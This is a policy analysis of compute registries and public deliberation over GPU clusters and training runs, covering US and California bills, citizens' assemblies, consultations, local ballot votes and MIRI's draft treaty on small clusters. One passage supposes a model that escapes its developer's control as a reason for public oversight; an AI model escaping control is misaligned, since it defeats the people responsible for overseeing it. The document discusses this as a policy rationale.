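Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters is the closest thing to a public compute registry, and it was built without any legal power. Its researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" in material from 2019 to 2025 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the clusters mentioned in the articles. They added systems from GPU rental marketplaces and existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, then looked up each cluster by hand. For clusters that started up after 2024, the cut-off is a fixed 1,000 H100-equivalents, low enough to include most of the mid-sized range.

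Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 its dataset covered 10–20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. The dataset included less than 4% of Google's own chips. A ranking of companies based on these entries would partly reflect how much each company discloses about its hardware. The dataset is very useful for looking up a known cluster, but proving that a company has no other clusters would require a register with legal force.

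Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed two federal registers, which King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes as part of a package he unveiled on July 21, 2026. One bill, S.5061, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a public registry of frontier models. Developers would have to register before putting a covered model on the market. At least 21 days before release, they would also have to give the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights, for a private examination.

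S.5061 has no compute threshold. It covers models that perform well, or could after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. A board of experts would choose the tests. A model from a mid-sized cluster could qualify if it performed well enough on one of these tasks, but readers of the registry would learn about the cluster only if the Institute decided to ask for that information.

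Warner's other bill, S.5054, covers buildings. It would require any data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, enough for roughly 17,000 to 25,000 H100s, to report its water and electricity use, backup power and distance from neighbouring property. New sites would submit estimates at least 180 days before opening. Existing sites would report within 180 days of the bill becoming law and then every year, and two federal agencies would publish the results annually. Operators that carelessly fail to report could face penalties of up to $50,000 a day, fifty times New York's daily penalty for failing to register. The Barragán-Beyer House bill sets a higher threshold of 50 megawatts and covers only AI data centres.

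The law firm King & Spalding lists monthly water use, greenhouse gas emissions and the fuel kept on site among the things sites would report under S.5054, but not the number of chips. Neighbours would learn much more from this than AI researchers would. The bill would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented the reporting, which could open up records held by utilities and landlords. The firm doubts that either of Warner's bills will pass in its current form before this Congress ends, though it thinks the issues could return in 2027.

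S.5054 is hard to reconcile with the security argument for keeping a registry confidential. The bill would make public a site's backup generators and fuel supply, and a saboteur would surely learn more from those than from the number of GPUs. If Congress is willing to publish that information, it will have trouble explaining why GPU counts are too dangerous to release.

Under the newest proposal, California's SB 27, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of the sponsors. Starting in April 2027, the bill would also cap the share of compute that a developer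 could spend on frontier research and development, though the percentage is blank for now.

In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill but find many gaps in it. The cap applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. Independent verification of the monthly reports begins only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap does, and the regulator would have no power to audit the reports until then.

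The bill also lets each company choose how to count its operations. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that used half of its H100s for research and half for customers could report a research share of 33% by counting the research chips at their 16-bit speed and the customer chips at their 8-bit speed. Its rivals would see that figure every month but could not tell that the true share of chips was 50%.

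SB 27 may not survive in this form, or at all. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it. SB 27 also wouldn't require the owner of a typical mid-sized cluster to publish anything, because very few such owners spend a billion dollars a year on research.

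### Owner and location

The owner's name is the easiest item to publish. Companies announce their large clusters to impress investors and universities announce theirs to attract staff, so many owners are already known. McKernon and colleagues note that company registers have long identified someone who can accept legal papers for a company, and New York will publish the names of large AI developers. A public list of cluster owners would mostly add those who have not announced their clusters. Some may have good reasons for secrecy, such as defence work, and a narrow exemption could cover them.

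The security objection to publishing exact addresses is stronger for a mid-sized cluster than for a large site such as Colossus 2. There is little point in hiding the address of a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts, because people can already find it from planning files, power lines or Epoch AI. A thousand H100s draw only about a megawatt and can sit in one hall of a shared building, where an outsider might never find them without a register. Publishing their exact address would therefore reveal more and be more useful to a thief.

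For clusters below some size, the public register could list only the county or city, while officials keep the street address. Researchers could still see which regions have the hardware, but burglars would find it harder to find the building. Delaying publication would not help prevent burglary, since the building will be in the same place next year.

### Capacity

Outsiders can often estimate a cluster's capacity from the chips its owner says it bought or from its power supply. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power demand by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and adding an allowance for cooling and other equipment. Anyone who knows the type of chip can reverse that calculation to estimate the number of chips. If S.5054 became law, many capacity figures would be semi-public whether or not a compute registry published them.

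Competitors mostly care about precise and recent numbers, so publishing a range would address much of the commercial objection. Epoch AI rounds the figures for Chinese clusters to one significant figure. If it treated other clusters the same way, Mistral's 13,800 chips would appear as 10,000 and CoreWeave's 79,000 H100-equivalents at Marble as 80,000. A cluster listed at 10,000 could have anywhere from 9,500 to just under 15,000. Rounded figures are still precise enough to study concentration or to see which clusters could support a large training run.

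Rounding can hide whether a cluster exceeds a legal threshold. A cluster of 96,000 H100-equivalents would appear as 100,000, and readers couldn't tell whether it had crossed the threshold in Biden's order. A regulator can avoid this by publishing ranges that begin and end at the thresholds. A range of "between 50,000 and 100,000" reveals little about the cluster's exact size but still shows which side of the threshold it is on.

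Delaying publication works less well for capacity figures because clusters grow so fast. If figures were published a year late, the public would have seen the Denton site's May 2025 capacity about three months after the site had grown more than sixteenfold. But a delay of a month or two would protect a purchase still under negotiation without making the register useless.

### Customer and purpose

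The public already knows some of the biggest tenants, such as OpenAI at Stargate Abilene. Smaller customers are usually not publicly known, and many would like to keep it that way. If a drug company suddenly rented 2,000 chips, competitors could infer that it had a promising project. OHGOOD would record rentals within about seven days, with less detail for low-risk ones. Its preference for full publication looks hard to defend here. Officials have a much better claim to customers' names than the public does, and could get them through know-your-customer rules for cloud companies.

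Rounding can't disguise a customer's name. Removing the name helps a bit, but a reader who knows that only one company in a city has just raised enough money to rent 5,000 chips can probably guess who the customer is. It is safer to publish aggregate figures, such as the share of a cluster's time that went to outside customers or the number of customers who used more than 1,000 chips at once. A register could name a customer later if a regulator found that the customer had broken the law.

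Purpose is hard to record because the same chips might train a language model one day, run a chatbot the next and simulate proteins for the rest of the week. The University of Florida's thousands of users do many more kinds of work. A single entry reading "AI research" would be accurate but too vague to be useful. SB 27's three categories are more informative, but a company has to decide which one each job belongs in, and an experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable could plausibly go in two of them. Yearly percentages for each cluster would be easy to publish and would not reveal any particular project, but readers should treat them as rough unless someone has audited the accounts.

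### Run size

Developers of open models tend to be willing to disclose how much compute they used for training. The Apertus and EngGPT2 teams published their figures, and outsiders can estimate the figures for other open models from their published size and training data. Companies with closed models are much more guarded. McKernon and colleagues agree with these companies and list training compute among the details that could help competitors or speed up a race.

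Delaying publication would address most of the concern that a public registry helps competitors. Disclosing a planned training run shows competitors what a company intends to do while they can still respond, so there is a good case for telling only officials. Once the model is on sale, competitors can test it themselves, and knowing how much compute it used is less useful to them. A registry could collect the figure in confidence before training starts and publish it, perhaps as a range, when the model is released.

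A company might train a model on its own cluster, use it only to speed up its own research, and never release it. A rule that delays publication until release would then keep the training run secret permanently. Requiring publication at release or a year after training ends, whichever comes first, would close this gap. Companies would fight this deadline because it would reveal projects they never meant to announce.

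## Proposals for public deliberation before clusters are built or models trained

Listing a planned cluster in a public register doesn't give people a say in whether it is built or what the owner trains on it. To give them one, a law would have to require the owner to announce the plan and whoever decides on it to hear the public first. Americans already have a say over many data centres because towns control land use, but no law seems to give them a say over training runs.

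### The case for asking the public

The argument for public deliberation starts with who bears the risk. The profit from a model goes to the company that trains it, but if the model helps someone make a weapon or escapes the company's control, most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a manifesto from an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, adds that the heads of AI companies each expect a competitor to move faster, so even one who wanted to slow down would fall behind by doing it alone.

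Supporters of public deliberation don't think leaving decisions to officials solves the problem. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) points out that governments struggle to understand AI and so rely on the academics and business leaders who develop it or invest in it, many of whom have a direct interest in the rules. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but how much risk to accept in exchange for better medicines is a question about values that engineers have no special claim to answer.

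In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, expects opposition to AI to grow as long as a few people whom the public sees as out of touch make all the decisions. Congress could step in, but Frazier argues that a large share of Americans would reject whatever it decided because they distrust it.

This is a good case for letting the public set the rules, but a weaker one for a public decision on each cluster or training run, since people could decide once which risks they will accept and leave inspectors to apply the answer. However, a general rule may overlook something that matters a lot to people living near a cluster, who are usually the ones who turn up to object.

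### A local veto and a public list of sites

Proposals that use a training threshold tend to leave the decision with officials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that only companies that accept oversight be allowed to accumulate enough chips for such a run. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, describes a Federal AI Administration that would follow each model above the same threshold through five phases, from the first idea to the period after release. The developer would need the agency's approval to move from one phase to the next.

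Proposals for citizens' assemblies have no compute threshold. Nobody appears to have published a plan that requires public deliberation above a set number of FLOP or FLOP/s.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* comes closest to requiring public deliberation before clusters are built, though it measures data centres in megawatts. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects, including one giving affected communities the power to approve or reject each new AI data centre. The Department of Energy would also publish quarterly reports on each site's energy and water use, emissions, noise, jobs and agreements with utilities and governments, which would amount to a public list of sites.

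The bill covers sites above 20 megawatts, or roughly 14,000 to 20,000 H100s, if they have liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Two eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, so nearly any large AI cluster would qualify. The bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", regardless of its power. It doesn't define "at scale", so it is unclear how small a cluster could be covered.

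The quarterly reports would make a poor compute registry because they needn't include the number of chips. The veto is vague because Sanders doesn't say who counts as an affected community, or whether such a community would decide through its council, a vote or something else.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on AI data centers to slow AI down and give democracy a chance to catch up, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. When they announced the bill in March, it was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that Ocasio-Cortez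 introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors.

### Forms of deliberation

"Public deliberation" can mean anything from a web form to a vote that stops a project. In notice and comment, an agency publishes a plan, anyone may write in, and an official decides. At a public hearing, people speak to a council or planning board, which then votes. An impact statement is a study of a project's likely effects, which an agency publishes in draft so that people can criticise it. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears experts and debates the issue before it reports.

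| Form | Who decides | Does the public's view bind? | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and written comment | An official | No, though the official may have to reply | 1–2 months for comments, up to 6 for a complex rule |
| Public hearing | A council or board | No, but members may face the speakers at the next election | Weeks to months |
| Impact statement | The agency that wants to act or must give permission | No, but opponents can sue over a poor study | Often years |
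| Citizens' assembly | The assembly, or whoever receives its report | Only if a law says so | Months |
| Local ballot measure | Voters | Usually | Until the next suitable election |

The comment periods in the table come from *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI rules. They apply when an agency makes a general rule, but a law could set a shorter period for a single cluster.

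### Two plans for citizens' assemblies

One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would set goals and "red lines", such as which risks are unacceptable and what safeguards every company must have. A technical body accountable to the assemblies would turn these into standards. The standards would bind every company, so that none could gain by cutting corners. Existing governments would enforce them through control of the chip supply, regulation, lawsuits and public shareholdings in AI companies.

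GAIA wouldn't review clusters one by one. One Project wants the people affected by a decision to make it, at the most local level possible, and its example is a town deciding about a new data centre. Safety and environmental standards would stay global so that places don't compete to have the weakest. A company with a 5,000-chip cluster would therefore follow GAIA's rules on what it trained and ask its neighbours about the building.

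Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council would have a much smaller job. Its 100 members, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values developers train a model to follow. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the submissions but not choose among them.

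A developer would have to train its model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts with that requirement. A developer that didn't want those contracts could ignore the Council. Frazier expects few would, and thinks large private customers would start to prefer approved models too. That may be right for the biggest companies, but a start-up with 1,000 chips and no government customers would lose nothing by ignoring the Council. The Council would have no authority over how much compute anyone used.

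Both plans would give the public more power than past assemblies have usually had. One Project cites Ireland's assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, but Irish voters made those decisions by referendum. It also says the recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate were binding, but they had no legal force, and the French government weakened or dropped many of them.

### When a developer knows how large a run will be

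People can deliberate on a training run only if they know about it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, sets out what a developer typically knows at each stage. It describes the times as approximate because companies say little about how they work.

| Stage | When | What the developer knows |
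|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | The most compute it could have, roughly how big the model will be |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | The design, the amount of data, a first training plan |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and a better estimate of compute |
| Committing resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final set-up and a confident estimate |
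| Start of training | Day 0 | How much compute the run is actually using |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The exact total |

They recommend that developers notify the European Commission, as the AI Act requires, when they commit resources. By then the estimate is good and the developer hasn't yet spent most of the money. This is early enough for an official who only has to open a file, but too late for a public procedure, because even a 30-day comment period would close at least 16 days after the developer had meant to start. The EngGPT2 team's costs work out at about €2 per GPU-hour, so leaving 10,000 chips idle would cost around €480,000 a day. A developer could fill some of the gap with other jobs, but would be very reluctant to do this for every large run.

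Earlier notice would give the public more time but fewer details to discuss, because a developer that is still running small experiments may change its plans, including the design and the amount of data. A developer could instead seek approval for a compute ceiling, such as "no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP this year", much as a builder gets permission for a maximum height. The public would then be judging a model that had not yet been designed, and developers would presumably ask for a generous ceiling.

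Erben and colleagues also warn that some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model instead of starting again. There is then no single point at which the developer commits to training, so there is no clear time to hold a hearing beforehand.

A cluster is much easier to fit into a public procedure than a training run. Its owner builds it once and has to find power, space and money months ahead, so a three-month hearing could run alongside the planning without leaving any chips idle. It also has an address, so officials can tell whom to notify.

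A hearing on a cluster can establish the most that the owner could do with it, but not which models the owner will train in three years, because the owner doesn't know yet. An owner that rents out its chips may not even know who its customers will be. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute, so a cluster that seemed harmless at the hearing could later train a model that would have alarmed the participants.

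A planning board could ask a cluster's owner to come back to the board before any training run above a set size. But most boards have power only over land use, which covers noise, traffic and water. They would need a new law to attach conditions to software.

### What happened when governments asked for comments

The best-documented American case is a public consultation on whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to hold it. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) sorted the responses and checked what the agency did with them.

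NTIA asked 52 questions between February 20 and March 27, 2024, and received 326 distinct comments. Individuals sent 241 of them, 81 anonymously, and most identifiable individuals had a direct stake, for example as engineers, artists or teachers. Very few wrote simply as consumers. Most commenters answered only one or two questions. The head of NTIA promoted the consultation in a couple of speeches at Washington think tanks, and Aaronson found no sign of round tables or wider outreach, though some may have taken place. The agency's final report in July barely mentioned the comments. When Aaronson asked for an interview about this, NTIA agreed and then cancelled.

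Most of NTIA's commenters favoured open models. In a YouGov poll of 1,128 people the year before, which Aaronson also cites, 23% supported open-sourcing powerful models, 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. The question may have been slightly leading, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the commenters weren't representative of the public.

Aaronson's title may be slightly unfair to NTIA. The agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being, which is roughly what most commenters wanted. Their comments may have influenced the report without being credited in it, but outsiders can't tell because NTIA didn't explain how it used them.

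Other countries did little better. Aaronson and Moreno compared the NTIA consultation with one in Australia, which drew 510 submissions, and one in Colombia, which drew 73, 57.5% of them from academia. None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely or gave much sign of responding to what it heard. Australia tried hardest to reach people in other ways, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and round tables for another 204. These live events may have reached more people than its call for submissions, but it published no details of who attended.

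NTIA received only 326 comments when it asked the whole United States about the future of open AI models, and a proposed cluster of 3,000 chips would attract much less interest. An agency that asked about each mid-sized cluster should expect a handful of comments, mostly from the owner's friends, its rivals and a few determined neighbours. Those comments could still be useful even if they weren't representative, since a neighbour might know, for example, that the substation floods.

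### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) already requires US federal agencies to study the effects of, and alternatives to, any project that could significantly affect the environment before they build, fund or permit it, but an agency can still choose the harmful option.

These reviews can be slow. In 2020 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2023 Congress set a limit of two years, which agencies can extend. Opponents can also sue, claiming that a study missed something, so agencies make their studies longer. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court tried to discourage this by telling judges to give agencies more leeway.

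The Foundation for American Innovation's *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* (2025) considers what would happen if the government built its own data centres for a crash AI programme. It concludes that the programme would trigger NEPA and several other environmental laws, and that the government would have to use exemptions and waivers to move quickly. A private company that builds a cluster on its own land with no federal money or permits can usually avoid NEPA. NEPA's coverage of mid-sized clusters is therefore largely incidental, and depends on where the money and land come from.

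An AI impact statement could cover what an owner planned to train as well as the cluster's water and power use. Though longer, it would be limited by the same lack of knowledge as a hearing.

### Votes on data centres

In November 2026, voters in ten US states decided to reject or restrict data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. The measures included outright bans and temporary moratoriums. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour of development.

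When opponents of a data centre force a vote, they nearly always win. But the 98% refusal rate in these 41 towns can't be applied to American towns in general, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry enough to put them there.

The concerns reported in local votes on data centres have little to do with whether the owner will train a dangerous model. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers have campaigned on for years. These are good reasons to object to a building, but rejecting it may not make AI safer, because a company that a town turns away can train the same model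 somewhere else.

A vote also isn't deliberation in One Project's sense. One Project says it doesn't want to put AI policy to a popular vote, and would use referendums mainly to ratify what an assembly had already worked out. The November voters could only answer yes or no. Voters who would have accepted a small cluster but not a huge one couldn't express that unless the measure included a size limit.

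### Delay, capture and secrecy

Critics' most common complaint is that deliberation takes too long. One Project replies that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, and that slowing reckless development is partly the point. That timeline is optimistic, since the French climate convention took about nine months and Frazier's Council would need three months for the briefing alone. Still, the objection is fairly weak against an assembly that sets general rules, which causes no delay once the rules exist. It is strong against requiring a hearing for each training run, because every run would have to wait.

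Delay in one country may also just move the work abroad. To prevent this, the Sanders bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. That would be an enormous intervention in world trade, and it wouldn't remove the chips that other countries already have.

Organised interests could also take over the process. The NTIA figures show this happening in written comment, and the same people tend to have time for evening hearings. Random selection helps a great deal, since members chosen by lot have no donors or re-election campaigns. But somebody still has to choose the experts and write the briefing. Frazier would have AI experts from government and industry compile the briefing, which gives AI companies a chance to influence the members before they start.

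Some critics think public input would be mostly for show. In *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short*, the Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, complains that OpenAI's experiments with democratic input were purely advisory and looked like market research. It also criticises a project in which Anthropic asked a sample of Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Their suggestions included "AI should be more convenient", which the Institute blames on the organisers for explaining too little. But Aaronson reports that a model trained on the public's rules in that project was less biased than one trained on the researchers' own, and just as capable at core tasks.

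The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Institute quotes, goes further and considers democratising AI a waste of resources and the wrong remedy. He would rather make existing government agencies more democratic. He has a point for mid-sized clusters, where a competent official who must explain each decision may serve the public better than a poorly attended hearing.

Companies also fear that they will have to reveal secrets. How serious this problem is depends on the form of deliberation. American agencies often let a company file a confidential version of a document alongside a public one, but then the public comments without seeing the most important facts. An assembly works better because it has only about a hundred members, few enough for all of them to sign confidentiality agreements. For a hearing on a cluster, disclosing the owner, the city and a rounded capacity would usually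 give people enough information to debate the proposal.

### Free speech and administrative law

In the United States, a rule that people must get approval before they speak is called a "prior restraint", and courts are very suspicious of such rules. Courts haven't settled whether this protects AI development. In the 1990s a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing a licence to publish his encryption program. The court reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, but it didn't extend this reasoning to object code, which only a machine reads. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use for training, but not a model's weights, because people don't discuss trillions of individual numbers.

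They also say that hardware falls outside the First Amendment. Requiring a hearing before installing chips is therefore much more likely to survive a legal challenge than requiring one before training a model on them, which is another reason to deliberate on clusters.

If courts did treat a training run as protected speech, the government could still require approval, provided it set clear standards, decided promptly, allowed court review and took on the burden of justifying any refusal. An official with a checklist could meet these conditions. An assembly free to reject a run because its members disliked it would lack clear standards, and a two-year impact statement would prevent a prompt decision. Mark and Scher note that a scheme doesn't need all these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content. A rule based purely on FLOP might qualify,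 but a public debate about what a model could say probably wouldn't.

Courts also now expect Congress to clearly authorise any federal agency rule of major economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a climate rule because it lacked such authorisation. Mark and Scher think it would be risky to base an approval scheme on the Defense Production Act, as Biden did with his reporting order. A new statute would solve this problem. Towns don't have the same problem when they use planning powers granted by their states.

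Issuing a rule can also take an agency seven or eight months, not counting the drafting. White House officials can take 90 days to review a draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the officials can take another 90 days to review the final version. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list come to 268 with the final White House review. The Commerce Department's plan to survey a few very large companies would have come close to the ten-company threshold, and a register of mid-sized clusters would far exceed it.

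Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt AI approval schemes from these procedures, including public comment. They want the government to be able to update its safety tests as fast as the technology changes, which is a sensible aim, but the exemption would remove the public's only guaranteed chance to influence the rules. People who want a fast regulator and people who want a democratic one may both support licensing but disagree about how to write the statute.

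### A university's 2,000-chip cluster

Suppose a university wants to install 2,000 H100s in a computing hall it already owns. The GPUs would draw about two megawatts and cost about $80 million at $40,000 each. Hundreds of researchers would share the cluster, but if all of it worked on one job at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^23 FLOP, the former US threshold for biological models, in a day and a half. It would take almost five months to reach 10^25 and four years to reach 10^26.

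Under notice and comment, the university could publish its plan six months before delivery, take comments for 30 days and have a decision from a state official well before the chips arrived. Few people would comment, but a biologist might point out how quickly the machine could pass 10^23 FLOP, and the official could then require the university to report any biological training run of that size. This condition would impose little burden, and it addresses the most worrying possible use of the cluster.

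A university that puts new servers in an existing building may not need planning permission, so there might never be a public hearing. If a new law required a hearing, the board could reasonably ask about cooling noise and the power supply. If someone asked what the university planned to train, it could only describe its rules for users and name a few early projects.

An impact statement could be required only if a federal agency were involved, for example through a grant, and the agency would probably exempt new equipment in an existing building. A full two-year review would do the university real harm. At their recent growth rate, the largest clusters would become roughly eleven times bigger in that time, and the university would have to redo its plans for newer chips.

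Local opponents could try to force a vote, and the university would have to wait for the election. Two megawatts would make little difference to most towns' electricity bills, but after November the university would be unwise to rely on voters to take that into account. The Sanders bill might block the upgrade before any vote. The cluster is well below 20 megawatts, but the bill's moratorium would still apply if a few hundred researchers training models counts as AI development "at scale".

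A state could convene one citizens' assembly to decide which clusters need a hearing, which need only a notice and which training runs the owners must report. Briefing a hundred citizens for three months about a single university's computer would be disproportionate. The assembly might well exempt university clusters below 5,000 chips, except for biological work. A university would then know its obligations before ordering hardware, and the public would have had a say without a hearing on that cluster.

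## Proposals to register and approve even small clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at every cognitive task. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that governments find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at the time, and put it under international monitoring. Under this proposal, an assembly could not exempt a university's 5,000-chip cluster, or even a 50-chip one.

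### Why a small cluster could matter

American and European lawmakers set their general thresholds at 10^25 FLOP or more because they were mainly worried about the biggest models. But a smaller cluster can reach the same total if its owner is patient. Scher and colleagues calculate that even 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. (They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which is optimistic but realistic.)

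Better algorithms are the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, a regulator would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate, so a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. In the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they write that inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable whether or not it would work.

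The draft therefore restricts research as well. According to MIRI's *Summary*, governments would control or ban work on more efficient AI chips, training spread across distant sites, and methods that greatly reduce the compute a general-purpose model needs. These research restrictions are the most drastic part of the treaty, and the cluster limit depends on them. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another advance of that size, developed in secret, would make 16 chips as useful as 115.

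### What developers could still train

Under the draft treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and governments would ban anything larger. They would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of those models' weights are public, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but they could limit how much people improve them.

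These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered the Swiss model Apertus and even Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which can run on a good home computer. The EngGPT2 team would have needed approval. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. A run at the approval threshold is a hundred times smaller, so it might cost about $10,000.

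To get permission for that $10,000 run, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would visit the site, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and approve the run in writing before training began. Either could refuse. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

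MIRI would rather limit abilities than compute, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, either. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and would brake hard. It acknowledges that it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts, and that 10^22 is too little even with better algorithms developed illegally.

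A low limit also leaves room for algorithmic progress before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined would happen in one to two years. One of those years has passed. If algorithms improved threefold in that time, a 10^24 FLOP training run can now achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, the amount the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. V3 was near the state of the art in August 2025. Negotiators who adopted the draft's numbers today would have a much smaller safety margin than MIRI intended.

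### Finding chips that people already own

Tracking only new chips as they leave the factory would be easier, but Scher and colleagues think the existing stock could already be enough to train a dangerous model. Their plan starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the limits fastest.

| Deadline | Clusters to find, in H100-equivalents | Some of the most useful methods within a country |
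|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellite images |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Owners' reports, sales records, interviews with builders and technicians |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, sting operations |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Owners' reports, offers to buy or store chips, watching the black market |

Every owner of a cluster above the limit would have to report to their own government. Officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell. Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are once inspectors had secured them. Governments would move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of monitored buildings, and the owners would still own their chips and use them remotely.

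Each government would then send the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters, giving the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. This would be a full compute registry, but it would be read by treaty officials and member governments rather than the public.

The treaty's deadlines are not quite consistent. Its text gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. On the team's own assumptions, a hidden cluster of 90 H100s could finish a banned 10^24 FLOP training run in about 130 days, so it could complete five within the two years.

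Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 probably can't be reliably monitored, though it thinks a two-year run might attract attention. The rule would therefore work best on owners who register their clusters as required, and they are presumably the least likely to be building a superintelligence in secret.

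### Is 16 chips too few?

One commenter on the draft thought the limit was far too strict. The largest known training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 useful operations per second, so they would need nearly 2,000 years to match one of those runs. The commenter argued that because those runs haven't caused a catastrophe, there is no need to worry about a cluster that slow. They suggested a limit at which a cluster would still need 50 years to match one of the runs if algorithms became ten times better. That limit would be about 64 H100s.

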